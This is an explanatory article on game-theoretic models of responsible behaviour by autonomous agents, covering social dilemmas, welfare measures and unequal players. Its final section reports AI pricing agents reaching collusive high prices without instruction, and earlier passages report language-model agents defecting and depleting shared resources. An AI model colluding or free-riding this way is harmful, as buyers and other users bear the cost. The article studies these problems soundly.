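# Game-theoretic models of responsible behaviour in autonomous agents

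## Responsible choices as moves in a game

Game-theoretic models of responsible behaviour are mathematical descriptions of situations in which an autonomous agent must choose between an action that benefits itself and one that benefits everyone affected. An autonomous agent is a program or device that chooses its own actions to pursue goals set by a designer or user. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what others decide. Researchers use these models to work out when agents will act for the good of the group, and whether they will keep doing so once other agents start to exploit them. These questions become more practical as people delegate more tasks to software. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that competent agents that each act rationally for their own user can still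 produce a poor result for the users as a group.

In a simple case, two devices in a small wireless network each have a message for a receiver that is out of range, and each needs the other to relay it. Relaying uses battery and processing time, while dropping the message uses neither. *Game Theory in Wireless Networks* (Felegyhazi and Hubaux, 2006) calls this the Forwarder's Dilemma. A device gains 1 if its message is delivered and loses c, which is well below 1, if it relays the other's message. If c is 0.1, each device ends up with 0.9 when both relay and 0 when both drop. If only one relays, it ends up with −0.1 and the other gets 1. Each device therefore does best when only the other relays.

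### Players, actions and payoffs

To turn the case into a game, a modeller specifies the *players* (the two devices), the *actions* each can take (relay or drop), and the *payoff* each player receives for every combination of actions. The players choose simultaneously, meaning that each chooses without information about the other's choice, even if one device acts an hour after the other.

A payoff here is a material payoff, meaning what the agent receives, before counting any concern it may have for others. Game theory assumes that players consistently pursue their own utility, but as Raub, Buskens and Corten (2014) explain in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation*, a modeller can include a taste for fairness or a concern for the other player in that utility. Selfishness is an extra assumption, and a useful starting point because if selfish agents already behave well in some situation, there is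 no problem to solve.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The Forwarder's Dilemma is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game in the field. In the usual story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each a deal for confessing. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both confess than if they both stay silent. Game theorists call staying silent "cooperating" (with the other suspect) and confessing "defecting".

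*Computational Transcendence* (Deshmukh and Srinivasa, 2022), a paper on designing software agents that behave responsibly, uses a version with the payoffs below. Each cell gives agent A's payoff first and agent B's second.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **A defects** | 10, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are conventionally labelled T, R, P and S. T, the temptation, is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (10). R is the reward for mutual cooperation (6), P is the punishment for mutual defection (1), and S, the "sucker's" payoff, is the payoff for cooperating with a defector (0). Any game with two such actions in which T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs for the two relaying devices (1, 0.9, 0 and −0.1) follow the same order.

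If agent B cooperates, agent A gets 6 for cooperating and 10 for defecting, so defecting is A's *best reply*, the action that gives it the most given what the other player does. If B defects, A gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so defecting is again the best reply. An action that beats every alternative whatever the others do is called *dominant* (or strictly dominant, to exclude ties), so defecting is dominant for A. The game is symmetric, so B defects as well, and each agent gets 1 when each could have had 6.

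The argument only requires A to know its own payoffs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) observes, A does not have to know B's payoffs or believe that B is rational.

Mutual defection is also a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which everyone is playing a best reply, so nobody gains by changing alone. It is the only equilibrium in this game. From mutual cooperation, either agent gains 4 by switching to defection. If one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator gains 1 by switching. From mutual defection, an agent that switches falls from 1 to 0. Equilibrium is broader than dominance, and many games have equilibria but no dominant action. When two transmitters share one radio channel, for instance, each should transmit if the other is silent and stay silent if the other transmits.

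Felegyhazi and Hubaux attribute the poor outcome of their relaying game to a lack of trust between the players, which is at most half of the explanation. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) separates two motives for defecting. Fear is present when P > S (better to defect than to be exploited), and greed is present when T > R (better to exploit a cooperator than to join it). The prisoner's dilemma has both. If A were certain that B would cooperate, only the greed would remain. With these numbers, that certainty would increase A's incentive to defect, since defecting gains A 4 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector.

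The situation is a dilemma because A's cooperation raises the combined payoff whatever B does, even though it lowers A's own. Together the two agents receive 12 if both cooperate, 10 if only one does, and 2 if neither does. If B cooperates, A's cooperation lowers A's payoff by 4 and raises B's by 6. If B defects, it lowers A's payoff by 1 and raises B's by 9.

The order T > R > P > S does not guarantee that mutual cooperation has the highest total payoff. If T were 14 with the other payoffs unchanged, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but two agents who took turns exploiting each other would each average 7 a round, more than the 6 each would get by always cooperating. Many authors therefore add the condition that R be at least the average of T and S. Here R is 6 and that average is 5, so the condition holds.

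### Many players: the public-goods game

Plenty of situations involve more than two agents and more than a yes-or-no choice. A group of agents may share a data store or a communication channel that each can help maintain, a little or a lot. The standard model is the public-goods game. Each of N agents starts with an endowment E and decides how much of it, x, to put into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor m, the multiplier, and the group then divides it equally among all N agents, including any that put in nothing. Agent i ends up with

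E − xᵢ + (m / N) × (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N)

that is, with whatever it kept plus an equal share of the enlarged pot.

With four agents and a multiplier of 1.6, an agent that contributes one unit adds 1.6 units to the pot and gets back 1.6 / 4 = 0.4. The other three also receive 0.4 each, so the contribution leaves the group 0.6 better off and the contributor 0.6 worse off, whatever the others contribute. If each agent has an endowment of 10 and contributes either all of it or nothing, the payoffs are as follows.

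| Other agents contributing | Payoff for contributing 10 | Payoff for contributing 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 14 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 16 | 22 |

Withholding yields 6 more than contributing in every row, so it is the dominant action. Yet each agent gets only 10 if all four withhold, compared with 16 if all four contribute. The largest payoff in the table, 22 in the bottom right corner, goes to an agent that is free-riding, which means it benefits from the others' contributions without contributing itself.

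The dilemma exists only when the multiplier m is between 1 and the number of agents N. An agent gets back m / N for each unit it contributes, so it gains by withholding whenever m is below N. The group gets back m for each unit, so it gains from contributions whenever m is above 1. With four agents and a multiplier of 5, each unit would return 1.25 to its contributor, and selfish agents would contribute everything. With a multiplier of 0.9, each contribution would reduce the group's total, so nobody should contribute.

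The table also shows that a group like this can tolerate some irresponsible members before its responsible members lose by taking part, which is impossible in a two-player game. Three contributors with one free-rider get 12 each, more than the 10 they would have if nobody contributed. Two contributors with two free-riders get only 8 each and would have been better off without the scheme.

Both games are *social dilemmas*, meaning that each player gains by taking an action that leaves them all worse off if everyone takes it.

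### What makes a choice responsible

Deshmukh and Srinivasa define responsible behaviour by an autonomous agent as choosing an action aligned with collective welfare even though the agent would benefit more from other available, irresponsible actions. They consider cooperation the responsible choice in the prisoner's dilemma, and forwarding other agents' messages the responsible choice in a network.

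Under this definition, an action is responsible only if it serves collective welfare and some other action would give the agent a higher payoff. Suppose the network's operator pays each device 0.2 for every message it relays, and relaying costs the device 0.1. The devices will relay and everyone will get their messages, but no device will have acted responsibly, because none could gain by refusing. A designer may well prefer this arrangement, but it secures the good outcome by removing the temptation, not by building an agent that resists it.

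Responsibility in this sense is a property of choices and is separate from blame and legal liability, which the word often means elsewhere. A device that relays a message has chosen responsibly even if the next device loses it. A device whose battery dies halfway through has not chosen irresponsibly, even though the sender is as badly off as if the device had dropped the message on purpose, and the device's owner might owe the sender compensation.

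The definition also leaves open what collective welfare is and whose welfare counts. Cooperation and responsibility coincide in the two games above because only the players are affected. They may not coincide in other games. Firms in a price-fixing cartel, as Raub and colleagues note, also cooperate with one another, but at everyone else's expense. Each game therefore needs its own argument for which action is the responsible one.

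### Three meanings of "stable"

Even if the responsible action is clear and all the agents are taking it, they may not continue to. People call such a state "stable" in quite different senses, and mutual cooperation may be stable in one sense but not at all stable in another.

The narrowest meaning is that no agent gains by deviating once. This is the condition for a Nash equilibrium of the single game, and responsible behaviour does not meet it in either game above. An agent gains 4 by leaving mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and 6 by leaving full contribution in the four-player public-goods game.

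Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium of a repeated game even though it is not an equilibrium of any single round. After each round, the same two agents meet again with continuation probability δ, and each follows a rule that can respond to what happened in earlier rounds. For example, an agent might cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. Against a partner that follows this rule, a defector gets 4 more than it would by cooperating in the round in which it defects, but at most 1 in each later round, instead of the 6 that continued cooperation would have brought. Defecting therefore lowers its expected total payoff unless the series is likely to end soon.

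The third meaning concerns whole populations. Many agents of various types meet one another, and the types that earn more become more common, perhaps because designers copy whatever works. A population has *resistance to invasion* if a few agents of another type do worse than the rest and so do not spread. The idea comes from biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory* trace an early definition of an "evolutionarily stable strategy" to a 1973 paper on animal conflict by John Maynard Smith and George Price, and Maynard Smith credited Price with the idea. Deshmukh and Srinivasa apply it to networks, calling a network resilient if a small group of selfish adversaries cannot exploit the others so heavily that cooperating is no longer worthwhile. Agents that always cooperate in single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma lack this resistance, because a lone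 defector among them collects 10 at every meeting while they collect about 6. A population of defectors does resist cooperators, since a lone cooperator gets 0 where the defectors get 1.

A rule can be an equilibrium of the repeated game without being evolutionarily stable. If a few agents that always cooperate join a population that cooperates until another agent defects, nobody defects and everyone earns 6 a round. Agents neither gain nor lose by switching to unconditional cooperation, so the number of unconditional cooperators can drift upwards. Once there are enough of them, a defector can profit by exploiting them.

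### Where the models come from

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, of the Rand Corporation, ran the first known experiment with the prisoner's dilemma in early 1950. They had two colleagues play it a hundred times to see whether real players would settle on the equilibrium, and the two did not defect throughout. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, replied in written comments that a hundred linked rounds are a different game from a single round, and he described the rule of cooperating until the other player defects. Albert Tucker supplied the story about the prisoners. In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah studied the game on a much larger scale. Their publisher, the University of Michigan Press, describes their book as an account of many experiments on how people come to trust or betray a partner. Robert Axelrod then ran computer tournaments, reported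 in 1980, in which programs submitted by others played the repeated game against each other. A very short program called tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, did especially well.

In 1996, the computer scientists Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites had learning programs play the prisoner's dilemma. Two decades later, Leibo and colleagues trained neural networks on small video games with the same conflict of interests. In one of them, two players gather apples and can use a beam to knock each other out of play for a while. No single action in that game counts as defecting, so Leibo and colleagues treat cooperation as a property of an agent's whole policy, its rule for acting in every situation, and judge it by how often the agent fires the beam. The most recent players are language models, which can read a game's rules in plain English and play without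 being trained on it. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public-goods game. When the models played a game only once, with no added incentive to cooperate, both large and small models defected throughout.

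## Choosing the game that fits the situation

The prisoner's dilemma is one of several games in which an agent's interest can conflict with the group's. The others have different equilibria and need different remedies, so a modeller has to identify the agents' game before trying to change their behaviour. For two agents with two actions each, the modeller lists the actions, estimates each agent's payoff in each of the four outcomes, ranks each agent's payoffs, and identifies the game from the rankings.

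### From payoffs to a game

Suppose two agents each have a large job to run on the same server. Each can throttle its job (cooperate) or run it at full speed (defect), and the modeller estimates how much useful work each gets done in an hour. If both throttle, each gets 6. If only one throttles, its job stalls and it gets 0, while the other gets 10. If both run at full speed, the server slows sharply and each gets 1. These are the payoffs of the running example, with T > R > P > S, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

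Now suppose two jobs at full speed crash the server, and each agent loses work worth 4. P drops from 1 to −4, which is below S. An agent facing a defector then does better by throttling, so the game is *chicken* (also called the snowdrift game).

Changing T produces a third game. Two warehouse robots can each go to a heavy crate that takes both of them to lift (cooperate) or carry small parcels alone (defect). Lifting the crate earns each robot 6. A robot that waits at the crate alone gets 0, while the other has all the parcels to itself and gets 5. If both carry parcels, they get in each other's way and earn 1 each. T (5) is now below R (6), and the game is a *stag hunt*, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

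| Game | T | R | P | S | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | defect | defect |
| Chicken | 10 | 6 | −4 | 0 | defect | cooperate |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 | cooperate | defect |

Greed is a reason to defect when T exceeds R, because defecting is then the best reply to a cooperator. Fear is a reason to defect when P exceeds S, because defecting is then the best reply to a defector. Chicken involves only greed, the stag hunt involves only fear, and the prisoner's dilemma involves both.

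Some payoff orders contain no dilemma. If R > T and S > P, cooperating is dominant, so selfish agents will do it unprompted. *Cognitive hierarchy theory and two-person games* (2016) calls this the harmony game. If T > P > R > S, defecting is dominant, and mutual defection is better for both agents than mutual cooperation. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025) lists this order as deadlock. The two relaying devices would be in deadlock if the burden of relaying a message outweighed the benefit of having one delivered, and persuading them to cooperate would then make both worse off.

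Chicken and the stag hunt are social dilemmas in a looser sense than the prisoner's dilemma, because whether defecting is the better choice depends on what the other agent does. Leibo and colleagues classify all three games as social dilemmas, requiring only that R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and that agents have a motive to defect from either greed or fear.

Getting the payoffs is the hard part of the procedure. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) built *GT-HarmBench*, a set of high-stakes scenarios for testing language models, by sorting 1,612 entries from a public list of AI risks into six standard games. They had a language model mark every game that could plausibly describe each entry. It found a real strategic interaction in 604 entries, which fitted about three games each on average. They had told the model to be generous, which inflates that number, but a short description of a risk also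 rarely settles how bad each outcome is for each party. Once the payoffs are known, naming the game is mechanical. A short program confirmed that the payoffs were in the intended order in 1,530 of the 1,535 finished scenarios.

A modeller can rank the outcomes correctly without exact numbers. In the server example, the modeller only needs to know whether a crash is worse for an agent than having its own job stall. If that is unclear, the safe course is to analyse both games and prefer a remedy that works in both.

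In chicken, however, the order of the payoffs does not determine which outcome has the highest total. Both agents giving way produces a higher total than one giving way only if 2R exceeds T + S. Among the chicken scenarios in *GT-HarmBench*, the total was higher when both gave way in 61%, equal in 33%, and higher when only one gave way in 6%.

### Giving way, trusting, and the wrong remedy

In the prisoner's dilemma an agent can choose without forecasting what the other will do. In the other two games it needs a forecast. Let q be the chance that the other agent cooperates. Cooperating then yields qR + (1 − q)S on average and defecting yields qT + (1 − q)P, so the gain from cooperating is

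q × (R − T) + (1 − q) × (S − P)

For the warehouse robots this comes to 2q − 1, so a robot should go to the crate if it thinks the other is more likely than not to be there. Both robots going to the crate is an equilibrium, and so is both carrying parcels. Which one they end up in depends on what they expect of each other. The trust required depends on the payoffs. If waiting alone at the crate also damaged a robot, so that S were −4, it would have to be more than 83% sure the other would be there. But once both are at the crate, no enforcement is needed, because neither gains by leaving.

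For the two jobs on the crash-prone server, the gain from cooperating is 4 − 8q, so an agent should throttle only if it expects the other to run at full speed. In two of the game's equilibria, one agent throttles and the other does not. Both throttling is not an equilibrium, because either agent could gain 4 by speeding up. In a third equilibrium, each agent throttles at random half the time, so the server crashes in a quarter of cases and each agent gets an average payoff of 3.

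That random equilibrium matters especially for software, because two copies of the same program with nothing to tell them apart can act differently only by chance. A tie-breaker, such as letting the job with the lower number go first, removes the crashes. If the agents take turns at full speed, each averages 5 a round, slightly less than the 6 each would get if both always throttled, but neither gains by breaking the arrangement in any round.

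Suppose a designer reassures the agents, perhaps by letting each send a credible message that it intends to cooperate, and this raises q from 0.2 to 0.8. The effect on the gain from cooperating differs in each game.

| Game | Gain from cooperating at q = 0.2 | Gain from cooperating at q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | −1.6 | −3.4 |
| Chicken | 2.4 | −2.4 |

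In the stag hunt, reassurance solves the problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, it fails at every value of q because an agent that believes the message has more to gain by defecting. In chicken, it does harm because it leads an agent that would have given way to push ahead.

Cobben and colleagues added descriptions of remedies to their scenarios and compared how often pairs of language models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff. In the chicken scenarios, mutual crashes rose from 6% of cases to 26% when the players could exchange messages and to 38% when they could sign contracts, because models that learned the other side would swerve often went straight. Contracts still improved outcomes by 3 percentage points on average across all six types of game, so someone who looked only at the average would have recommended them for chicken too.

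Reputation rules can fail in the same way. Much of the research on them uses the donation game, a special case of the prisoner's dilemma in which a player pays a cost to give another a larger benefit. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, 2026) takes the eight best-known rules that keep cooperation stable in the donation game and tests them in other games. In stag hunts, four of the eight could not keep out agents that cooperate with everyone, even those with a bad reputation.

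The opposite mistake, treating a stag hunt as a prisoner's dilemma, is more wasteful than dangerous. The designer may build monitoring and fines when a reliable message would have been enough.

### When one agent has to act: the volunteer's dilemma

The *volunteer's dilemma* fits a situation in which several monitoring agents watch the same database and all notice a fault. Any one of them can repair it, which reduces that agent's payoff by c. Every agent gets a benefit b, larger than c, if at least one of them repairs the fault, and nothing otherwise. The game resembles chicken in that each agent would rather another did the repair, but would do it itself if it knew that no other agent would.

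The game has an equilibrium for each agent, in which that agent repairs the fault and the others leave it alone, but nothing in the game determines which agent volunteers. If the agents are identical and cannot communicate, the natural prediction is the equilibrium in which each volunteers with the same probability v.

An agent will leave its choice to chance only if both actions give it the same payoff on average. Volunteering gives b − c for certain. Holding back gives b unless all the N − 1 other agents also hold back, which happens with probability (1 − v)^(N−1). Setting the two equal gives

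b − c = b × [1 − (1 − v)^(N−1)]

so (1 − v)^(N−1) = c/b, and therefore

v = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

The chance that nobody acts is (1 − v)^N. The results below are for a repair that costs a fifth of what it is worth (c/b = 0.2).

| Number of agents | Chance that a given agent volunteers | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% |

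Adding monitors therefore makes it less likely that anyone repairs the fault. The agents do not benefit from having more colleagues either, because each agent's average payoff is b − c regardless of how many there are. *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020) applies the same calculation to passers-by who see an injured person, and relates it to the bystander effect, the tendency of people to help less when others are present.

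*Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that experiments confirm the prediction that each person volunteers less often in a larger group, but typically do not find that the group as a whole fails more often. People in large groups evidently volunteer more than the equilibrium predicts. These experiments don't settle whether software agents would do the same, but a designer can avoid the question by putting one agent on duty. That agent has no reason to deviate, because it would rather incur c than lose b.

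Some jobs need more than one volunteer. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) analyses a version in which the group succeeds only if at least k agents volunteer. Volunteers give up some payoff whether or not the group succeeds. If k is 2 or more, a lone volunteer gives up that payoff and achieves nothing, so nobody volunteering is also an equilibrium.

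### When the group has to reach a target: the collective-risk game

The collective-risk game combines a target like this with an uncertain loss. Researchers introduced it to study cooperation on climate change, but it also fits agents that must each give up some capacity to prevent a shared system from failing. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool and then sees what the others gave. If the pool reaches 120 units by the end, the players keep whatever they did not contribute. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability p.

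Reaching the target costs the group 120 of its 240 units and leaves an average of 20 per player. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 × (1 − p) on average, so contributing is worthwhile for the group only when the risk p is above one half. At a risk of 0.9, withholding leaves each player an average of 4 units. At 0.4, it leaves 24, so a player who persuaded the others to contribute would make the group poorer on average.

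To find the equilibria, consider where the pool might end up, assuming the catastrophe is not certain.

- *Below 120.* Anyone who contributed would have done better to keep the money, so the only equilibrium here is that nobody contributes. It exists at every level of risk, because no single player can reach the target alone.
- *Above 120.* Someone could have given 2 units less without missing the target, so this is never an equilibrium.
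- *Exactly 120.* A player who gave x keeps 40 − x. The best alternative is to give nothing, which makes the group miss the target and leaves that player 40 × (1 − p) on average. The player is content only if x is at most 40p.

At a risk of 0.4, a selfish player would give at most 16 units, so six of them would give at most 96 and miss the target. At a risk of 0.5, the limit rises to 20 each, which is just enough to reach it. Above 0.5, the game resembles a six-player stag hunt, since reaching the target and giving nothing are both equilibria. At zero risk, any contribution is a pure loss, but four of the five language models that Huynh and colleagues tested still contributed.

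An equilibrium that reaches the target can be unfair. At a risk of 0.9, it is an equilibrium for four players to give 30 each and two to give nothing. The free-riders keep 40 each and the contributors keep 10, but a contributor that withdrew would get only 4 on average. Equilibria that reach the target also have no safety margin, because the pool totals exactly 120 and one player's mistake in the last round is enough to miss it. A designer who wants a margin has to pay for it or find agents that will give more than their own interest requires.

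### When responsibility takes many steps

Most agents take thousands of small steps, so we have to judge cooperation by the whole policy, as in the apple-gathering game. Leibo and colleagues introduced *sequential social dilemmas* for such cases. A game is a dilemma of this kind if the long-run payoffs of cooperating and defecting policies satisfy the same inequalities as T, R, P and S.

The payoffs have to be measured. For the gathering game, Leibo and colleagues trained peaceful policies in settings where apples were plentiful and a hit from the beam removed a player only briefly. They trained aggressive policies where apples were scarce and a hit removed a player for a long time. They then paired the policies in play and averaged the rewards. Two peaceful policies gave R, two aggressive ones gave P, and mixed pairs gave S and T. When the resulting game was a dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's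 dilemma.

They did the same for Wolfpack, a game in which two wolves chase a prey and earn more if both are nearby when it is caught. Depending on the settings, this produced all three games. But even when Wolfpack and the gathering game had the same payoff order, the agents learned differently. Agents with larger neural networks defected more in the gathering game, where hitting a rival takes skill, and cooperated more in Wolfpack, where hunting together takes skill. Those networks were tiny by present standards, so the direction of the effect may not carry over to current agents. The result still shows that a payoff table can leave out how hard each policy is to carry out, which matters.

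With more than two agents, a payoff table soon becomes unwieldy. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a *Schelling diagram*, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. The diagram has one curve for the payoff from cooperating and one for defecting, both plotted against the number of other agents that cooperate. The payoff table for the four-agent public-goods game gives the same kind of information in numbers, with one column for each curve.

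The diagram shows a dilemma if three conditions hold. The payoff must be higher when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects (16 against 10 here). A cooperator's payoff must be higher when everyone else cooperates than when no one else does (16 against 4). Defecting must also give a higher payoff than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or in both cases. If the defection curve is higher throughout, as it is here, the game is a many-player prisoner's dilemma. If it is higher only on the left, the game is like a stag hunt, and cooperation holds once enough agents have joined. If it is higher only on the right, the game is like chicken, and the group tends to settle at a mixture of cooperators and defectors near the point where the curves cross.

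A Schelling diagram also shows how many agents must cooperate before they do better than they would if everyone defected (three in the public-goods game). *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) observes that a dilemma generally takes more coordination to resolve when this number is larger.

Hughes and colleagues drew the diagrams for two five-player games that many researchers have used since. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more of them are left nearby, and a patch that the players strip completely never recovers. To get both cooperative and defecting policies, Hughes and colleagues changed the games, for example by stopping some agents from cleaning and others from picking the last apples in a patch.

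In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with a language model, GPT-6-Luna, on versions of the two games with hidden rules. They told some copies to care about the whole group and others to care only about their own score. In the harvesting game, an agent scored higher by defecting however many others cooperated, so both fear and greed were present. In the cleaning game, only greed was present. Fear was absent because a lone cleaner among defectors scored higher than it would have by defecting too, which would have left the orchard with no apples. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) also found greed to be the problem in Cleanup. This agreement is reassuring because the curves depend on which policies stand for cooperation and defection, and Guo and colleagues used only three runs for each mix of agents.

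The difference affected what one responsible agent could achieve. When Guo and colleagues put five different models in the same game, a single model that kept cleaning sustained the apple supply for all five, to its own disadvantage. In the harvesting game, the same model could not stop the other four from depleting the orchard, and it soon stopped trying.

### Unequal players

The games so far give every agent the same payoffs, which is convenient but unusual. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) counts 78 distinct two-player, two-action games in which neither player is indifferent between any two outcomes, and only 12 of them are symmetric.

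If the players differ, the modeller has to order T, R, P and S separately for each one. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, give the example of two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If each year in prison counts as a payoff of −1, then T, R, P and S are 0, −1, −2 and −3 for the first-time offender, and −5, −6, −7 and −8 for the repeat offender. Both face a prisoner's dilemma, and each can shorten their sentence by one year by defecting.

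However, comparing the prisoners' raw payoffs would be misleading. A repeat offender who betrays a loyal partner gets −5 while the partner gets −3, so an observer who judged behaviour by results would mistake the betrayer for the victim. Demir and colleagues therefore rescale each player's payoffs so that the player's worst outcome is 0 and best is 1, which makes the two prisoners' payoffs identical.

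Rescaling does not help if the players' payoffs are ordered differently. Suppose one of the two relaying devices moves within range of the receiver and no longer needs a relay. Its own messages always get through, so whatever the other device does, it gets 1 if it drops the other device's message and 0.9 if it relays it. It has no reason to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and the other device cannot influence it by threatening to stop relaying. Relaying still raises the pair's total by 0.9, but the device in range will do it only if it cares about the other device's payoff or if somebody pays it.

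## Deciding which choice is responsible and who answers for the outcome

A modeller who knows the game can tell what each agent is tempted to do. To call one of the actions responsible, the modeller also has to decide whose payoffs to count and how to compare outcomes that favour different agents.

### Adding payoffs or multiplying them

Deshmukh and Srinivasa give an example with three players, each choosing between actions called H and T (T here is an action, not the temptation payoff). If everyone chooses H, each gets 6. If one player chooses T, that player gets 1 and the others get 6. If two choose T, they get 10 each and the third gets 2. If all three choose T, each gets 0.

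| Players choosing T | Each T player gets | Each H player gets | Sum | Product | Product after adding 1 to every payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6 | 18 | 216 | 343 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 13 | 36 | 98 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 22 | 200 | 363 |
| 3 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Deshmukh and Srinivasa consider H the responsible choice, even though the sum of the payoffs is higher when two players collude against the third (22, compared with 18 when everyone chooses H). They measure collective welfare by the product of the payoffs, which they call the Nash bargaining metric, because the sum ignores how unequal the payoffs are. For a given total, the product is largest when the shares are equal, and here it is higher when everyone chooses H (216, compared with 200).

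The margin is narrow, and the result depends on where the payoff scale starts. If each player also receives a flat fee of 1 for taking part, the product becomes higher for collusion (363 against 343), and any fee above about 0.47 has the same effect. Yet the fee changes nobody's incentives, since players receive it whatever they do.

Anyone who uses the product therefore has to justify the zero point. John Nash's bargaining theory measures each payoff from what the player would get if the players failed to agree. If failure means that all three choose T, the zero point is 0 and the payoffs stay the same. A player can guarantee itself at most 2, by choosing H, so one could also set the zero point there. Subtracting 2 from every payoff gives a product of 64 when everyone chooses H and 0 for collusion, because the victim of collusion gains nothing. The fee drops out in both cases, since a player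 would get it even without an agreement. H has the higher product with either zero point, which is a better defence of it than the margin of 216 to 200 alone, although Deshmukh and Srinivasa do not make this argument. In another game, the two zero points might give different answers.

The sum has the opposite weakness, because changing the units of one player's payoffs can change which outcome has the higher sum, but adding a constant to them cannot. Tripling the victim's payoffs, for example, would give the outcome where everyone chooses H the higher sum (30 against 26) but leave the ranking by product unchanged. A modeller who uses the sum therefore has to justify treating a unit of one agent's payoff as equal to a unit of another's, which is easy for two identical routers but hard for a hospital's scheduling agent and an advertiser's agent.

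Repeating the game can also change the answer. If the same three players meet many times and take turns being the victim, each averages 7.3 a round, more than the 6 they would get by always choosing H. Their payoffs are also equal over the whole series, so the objection to inequality no longer applies.

### An invitation to collude

Deshmukh and Srinivasa also describe H as the dominant strategy, but their own payoffs contradict this. H is the better action when both of the other players choose H (6 against 1) and when both choose T (2 against 0). But when exactly one of them chooses T, a player gets 10 by choosing T and only 6 by choosing H. Deshmukh and Srinivasa also calculate that T has the higher average payoff, 5.25 against 5, if all combinations of the others' choices are equally likely, which would be impossible if H were dominant.

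Everyone choosing H is an equilibrium, as the paper states, but so is each of the three outcomes in which two players collude by choosing T. Once they collude, no player gains by switching alone, because a colluder that returned to H would drop from 10 to 6 and the victim would drop from 2 to 0 by choosing T. Collusion is hard to start, since a player that chooses T without a partner gets 1.

This makes it harder to say which action is responsible. When the other two players choose H, a player gives nothing up by also choosing H, so its choice is not responsible in the sense of resisting a temptation. It is tempted only when it expects one of the others to choose T. Refusing to join then lowers its payoff by 4, which looks responsible. But if the other player does choose T, refusing leaves payoffs of 6, 6 and 1, while joining leaves 10, 10 and 2. Joining produces a higher sum, product and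 minimum. A standard that ranks "everyone chooses H" above collusion can therefore still recommend colluding when someone else is about to choose T. The case for refusing has to rest on something other than the immediate outcome, such as discouraging future attempts to collude.

### When cooperation harms people outside the game

Unlike the victim in that example, buyers in a market are usually not players, so their payoffs are not in the table. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) models two sellers who each choose between a high price and the competitive one. The sellers' payoffs make this a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperating" means keeping the price high.

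*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market in which four sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to supply. At the competitive price of 1.33, where no seller gains by changing its price alone, each makes a profit of 0.08 per potential customer. At 2.05, the price that maximises their combined profit, each makes 0.20. If one seller cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05, it raises its own profit to 0.34 and reduces theirs to 0.08 each.

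Moving from the competitive price to the high one raises the sellers' combined profit by 0.48. It also raises the proportion of customers who buy nothing from 2% to 24%, and the rest pay more. By the standard formula for consumers' benefit under this kind of demand, buyers lose 0.66. The high price therefore gives a higher sum if only the sellers count, but a sum 0.18 lower if the buyers count too. Choosing between sums and products cannot correct for leaving out the buyers.

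Software can reach collusive prices without anyone intending it. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studies two sellers that set prices by Q-learning, a method in which a program estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation and corrects the estimates by trial and error. The programs were not instructed to collude, could not communicate, and remembered only the previous round's prices. They still earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought.

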